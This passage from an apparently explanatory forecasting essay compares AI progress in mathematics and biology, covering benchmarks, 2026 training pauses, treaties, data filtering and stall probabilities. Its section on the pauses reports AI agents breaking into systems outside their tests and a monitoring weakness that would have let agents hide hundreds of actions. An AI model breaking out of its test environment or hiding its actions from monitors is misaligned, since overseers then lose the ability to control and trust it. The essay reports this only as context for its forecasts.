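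Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging than the test scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' bias towards tasks that are easy to score.

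Both findings could be correct, in which case a lag might open up. Scores on tidy tasks would keep rising quickly while AI improved slowly at untidy work, including much of biology. But Naam's comparison covers only four months, and growth continued in that period, though it fell short of a bold forecast.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mainly because AI agents had broken into systems outside their tests.

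| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the riskier training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions | 11 days |

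Anthropic announced its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI continued to train and test models on a smaller scale during its August pause, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. It paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

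The August and September pauses at OpenAI add up to 25 days, which is far too short to count as a plateau. Losing all progress for 25 days would set Epoch AI's general index back by about one point. The pauses also affected general models, so they gave mathematics no advantage over biology.

New safeguards have a cost that outlasts a pause, but it is also small. OpenAI estimated that its extra monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. If that leaves 1/1.2 of the power for everything else, and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the resulting delay is

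log<sub>10</sub>(1.2) ≈ 0.079 years

That is about 29 days, and OpenAI would lose them only once.

Longer pauses are possible because the security problems remain. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A year-long pause is unlikely without an agreement, because a company that paused alone for that long would probably lose its lead to competitors.

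### Laws and treaties

Several prominent researchers now want such an agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano argued for years that AI progress would be gradual. He now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. thezvi reports both views in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

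A treaty would be harder to start than a company's pause, but it would probably last much longer. Negotiators would need months or years to write it, and countries would be reluctant to leave once they had agreed on how to check one another's compliance. A treaty is the most plausible political cause of a plateau lasting several years.

Its effect on the lag would depend on what it limited. Capping the computing power in a training run would slow every field. OpenAI has instead proposed using perplexity to set the pace, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

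perplexity = *e*<sup>−(average of ln *p*)</sup>

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. OpenAI's proposal concerns pretraining. If an agreement limited only pretraining, developers could still use reinforcement learning to make a model better at proofs, so the agreement might widen the gap between mathematics and biology.

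Neither kind of limit would stop people from using existing models. Mathematicians could keep asking them for proofs, and biologists could build more automated laboratories that use them.

### A lag made by policy

Developers or governments could also hold back biology on purpose while mathematics advanced. That would lengthen the lag without causing a plateau.

A developer can remove some biological material from a model's training data, which can delay the model's ability in biology. A developer can also train the model to refuse certain questions, which mostly delays the public's access to that ability and can make AI look worse at biology than it is. A lag created by refusals could end as soon as a company changed its rules, as OpenAI did for GPT-Rosalind-6.

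Restoring filtered data would take longer, since the developer would have to train the model again. But a model might work out some of the missing facts from what it knows, or a user might give it the relevant papers. A narrow filter would also leave most of biology in the training data. An AI that knew little about dangerous viruses could still surpass the best biologists at plant genetics or at analysing data from cancer cells.

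A broad filter would delay superhuman biology, and many medical benefits, more than a narrow one would. Ball worries that fear of AI improving itself will lead to policies that ban progress in biomedicine. Critics of narrow filters point out that general advances in biology also bring dangerous knowledge closer. Both objections are reasonable, and no filter avoids both completely.

Any such policy would also have to cover models that people can download, which already outscore specialists on written virology questions. If only a few companies filtered their data, the gap between mathematics and biology would grow in their models but not necessarily in the best AI available.

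People who want to use AI for alignment research might prefer this lag to any plateau, because theorem provers could keep improving while attackers would get less help. The lag would also slow medical research, and nobody has shown how long it could last.

### Biology after AI stops improving

Biology could change a great deal during a plateau. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) considers what would happen if strong regulation or a technical limit caused AI capabilities to taper off. TsviBT assumes that people would still have "current-shape AI", with roughly the same mix of abilities as today's systems. It could be faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable, and could have extra training of an ordinary kind, such as in robot simulations, but it could not have a significantly new design.

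TsviBT distinguishes tasks that this AI would speed up 10 or 100 times from tasks that it would speed up only a little, such as designing novel experiments and understanding concepts. An invented project of 100 weeks shows why the slower tasks matter most:

| Part of the project | Now | With AI | With AI and faster laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, coding and analysis, 100 times faster | 30 weeks | 0.3 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
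| Concepts and experiment design, 1.2 times faster | 20 weeks | 16.7 weeks | 16.7 weeks |
| Laboratory work | 50 weeks | 50 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Total | 100 weeks | 67 weeks | 42 weeks |

The hundredfold gain saves about 30 weeks, and doubling the speed of laboratory work saves another 25. Part of the laboratory speedup could come during the plateau, since training in robot simulations counts as ordinary. Biology might therefore become more than twice as fast without any new kind of AI.

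The lag could end even during a plateau, because current-shape AI includes models with extra training on familiar kinds of data. A developer could collect records of thousands of real decisions about which experiment to run. Training on them might fix the weakness in choosing experiments that LabBench found, without a general advance in AI. But if the weakness comes from an inability to form new concepts, more examples would help much less, and AI could remain behind the best biologists for as long as the plateau lasted.

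### The chance that a stall begins during the lag

To estimate the chance of a stall, suppose that one is equally likely to begin at any moment, at an average rate of *h* per year. Divide a lag of *L* years into *n* short intervals. The chance that no stall begins in any of them is (1 − *hL*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches *e*<sup>−*hL*</sup> as the intervals get shorter. So

chance that a stall begins during the lag = 1 − *e*<sup>−*hL*</sup>

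| Yearly rate *h* | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.30 | 14% | 45% | 78% |

These values of *h* are illustrative. METR's measurements of software tasks go back to 2019, and AI has kept improving since then, although some observers see a slow patch after GPT-4 in 2023. The chance of going seven years without a stall is *e*<sup>−0.7</sup>, or about 50%, if *h* is 0.10, and 12% if *h* is 0.30. This record favours the lower value but does not rule out the higher one. The rate could also change, for instance when spending can no longer grow as fast.

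A stall must also last to count as a plateau, but this formula counts a two-week pause the same as a ten-year treaty. If only a quarter of stalls last two years or more, the rate for those long stalls is *h*/4, and with a five-year lag the chances fall from 39% to 12% and from 78% to 31%.

A further difficulty is that *h* and *L* affect each other. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out that the fields AI is best at, such as coding and mathematics, resemble AI research. If AI's skill in them sped up that research, three to five years of progress might happen in less than one year. AI could also help produce better robots. That feedback would shorten the lag and make a stall from diminishing returns less likely.

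Politics could have the opposite effect. Fast progress alarms people, so a world heading for a short lag may be more likely to impose a pause. The direction of the link makes a large difference. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be six months or five years, and *h* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.30:

| How the lag and *h* are related | Average chance that a stall begins during the lag |
|---|---|
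| Unrelated | 29% |
| The short lag always comes with the low *h* | 40% |
| The short lag always comes with the high *h* | 18% |

Progress is most likely to halt between superhuman mathematics and superhuman biology if stalls are frequent and the lag between the two is long, because a longer lag leaves more time for a stall to begin. Events in 2026 support both links: AI seems to have accelerated research at Anthropic, and OpenAI stopped training twice after its agents behaved dangerously.

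### What forecasters have got wrong

Forecasts could help to estimate *L*, but forecasters have misjudged both AI's performance on biology tests and its usefulness in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but a test in 2025 found that o3 already did.

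Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the trial with beginners. Respondents expected about five times as many AI users to finish as actually did.

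In both cases, forecasters underestimated the gap between giving good advice and getting results. They expected AI to take longer than it did to excel at written biology, and to help beginners in the lab more than it did. Anyone who relies on such forecasts may therefore expect too short a lag between written biology and wet-lab biology. But two surveys are a small sample, and one concerned only beginners.

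### When forecasters expect the next milestones

AI Futures' forecast dates have changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after adding evidence about revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

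After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030. A forecast that moves three years mainly because of one piece of evidence could easily move again. thezvi, who takes the same evidence seriously, puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

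Other forecasters use different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined by performance in non-physical jobs. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about a more general AI that must also operate a robot. Epoch AI's projections for 2030 cover specific tasks in mathematics and biology.

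| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Assumes no slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Probably 2027 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Yes, no substantial deliberate one |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI can automate all white-collar work | Presumably the same |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | By 2030 | AI helps mathematicians formalise proof sketches and answers complex questions about biology protocols | Yes, current trends continue |
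| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | AI passes a set of tests done on a computer | No |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | AI passes harder tests and can assemble a complicated model car with a robot | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050, experts' median | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No, but assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |

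None of these milestones is superhuman biology. AI that could automate all white-collar work should be able to analyse biological data and plan experiments, but it might still need people to carry them out. If AI passed the best mathematicians at proving stated claims in 2026, AI Futures' figures imply a 35–65% chance that desk-based biology would follow in less than about a year and a half. The experts' median of 2050 would allow a lag of up to 24 years, but the lag could be much shorter because AI might surpass biologists long before it mastered every other occupation.

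Metaculus's two dates are just over four years apart. The difficulty of physical work may explain part of that gap, but the later question also includes harder tests of knowledge and conversation. Its physical task, assembling a model car, is much more predictable than keeping cells alive.

If *h* is 0.10, the chance that a stall begins during the lag is about 14% for a lag of a year and a half and 91% for one of 24 years. This calculation properly applies only to forecasts that assume no slowdown. Metaculus's users and the institute's panel should already have allowed for possible stalls when they chose their dates, so adding *h* to their forecasts would count some of that risk twice.

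Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projected that AI would help mathematicians formalise proof sketches by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in September 2026. AI has made less progress on biology protocols, where Astra still falls short of OpenAI's threshold for correcting published procedures.
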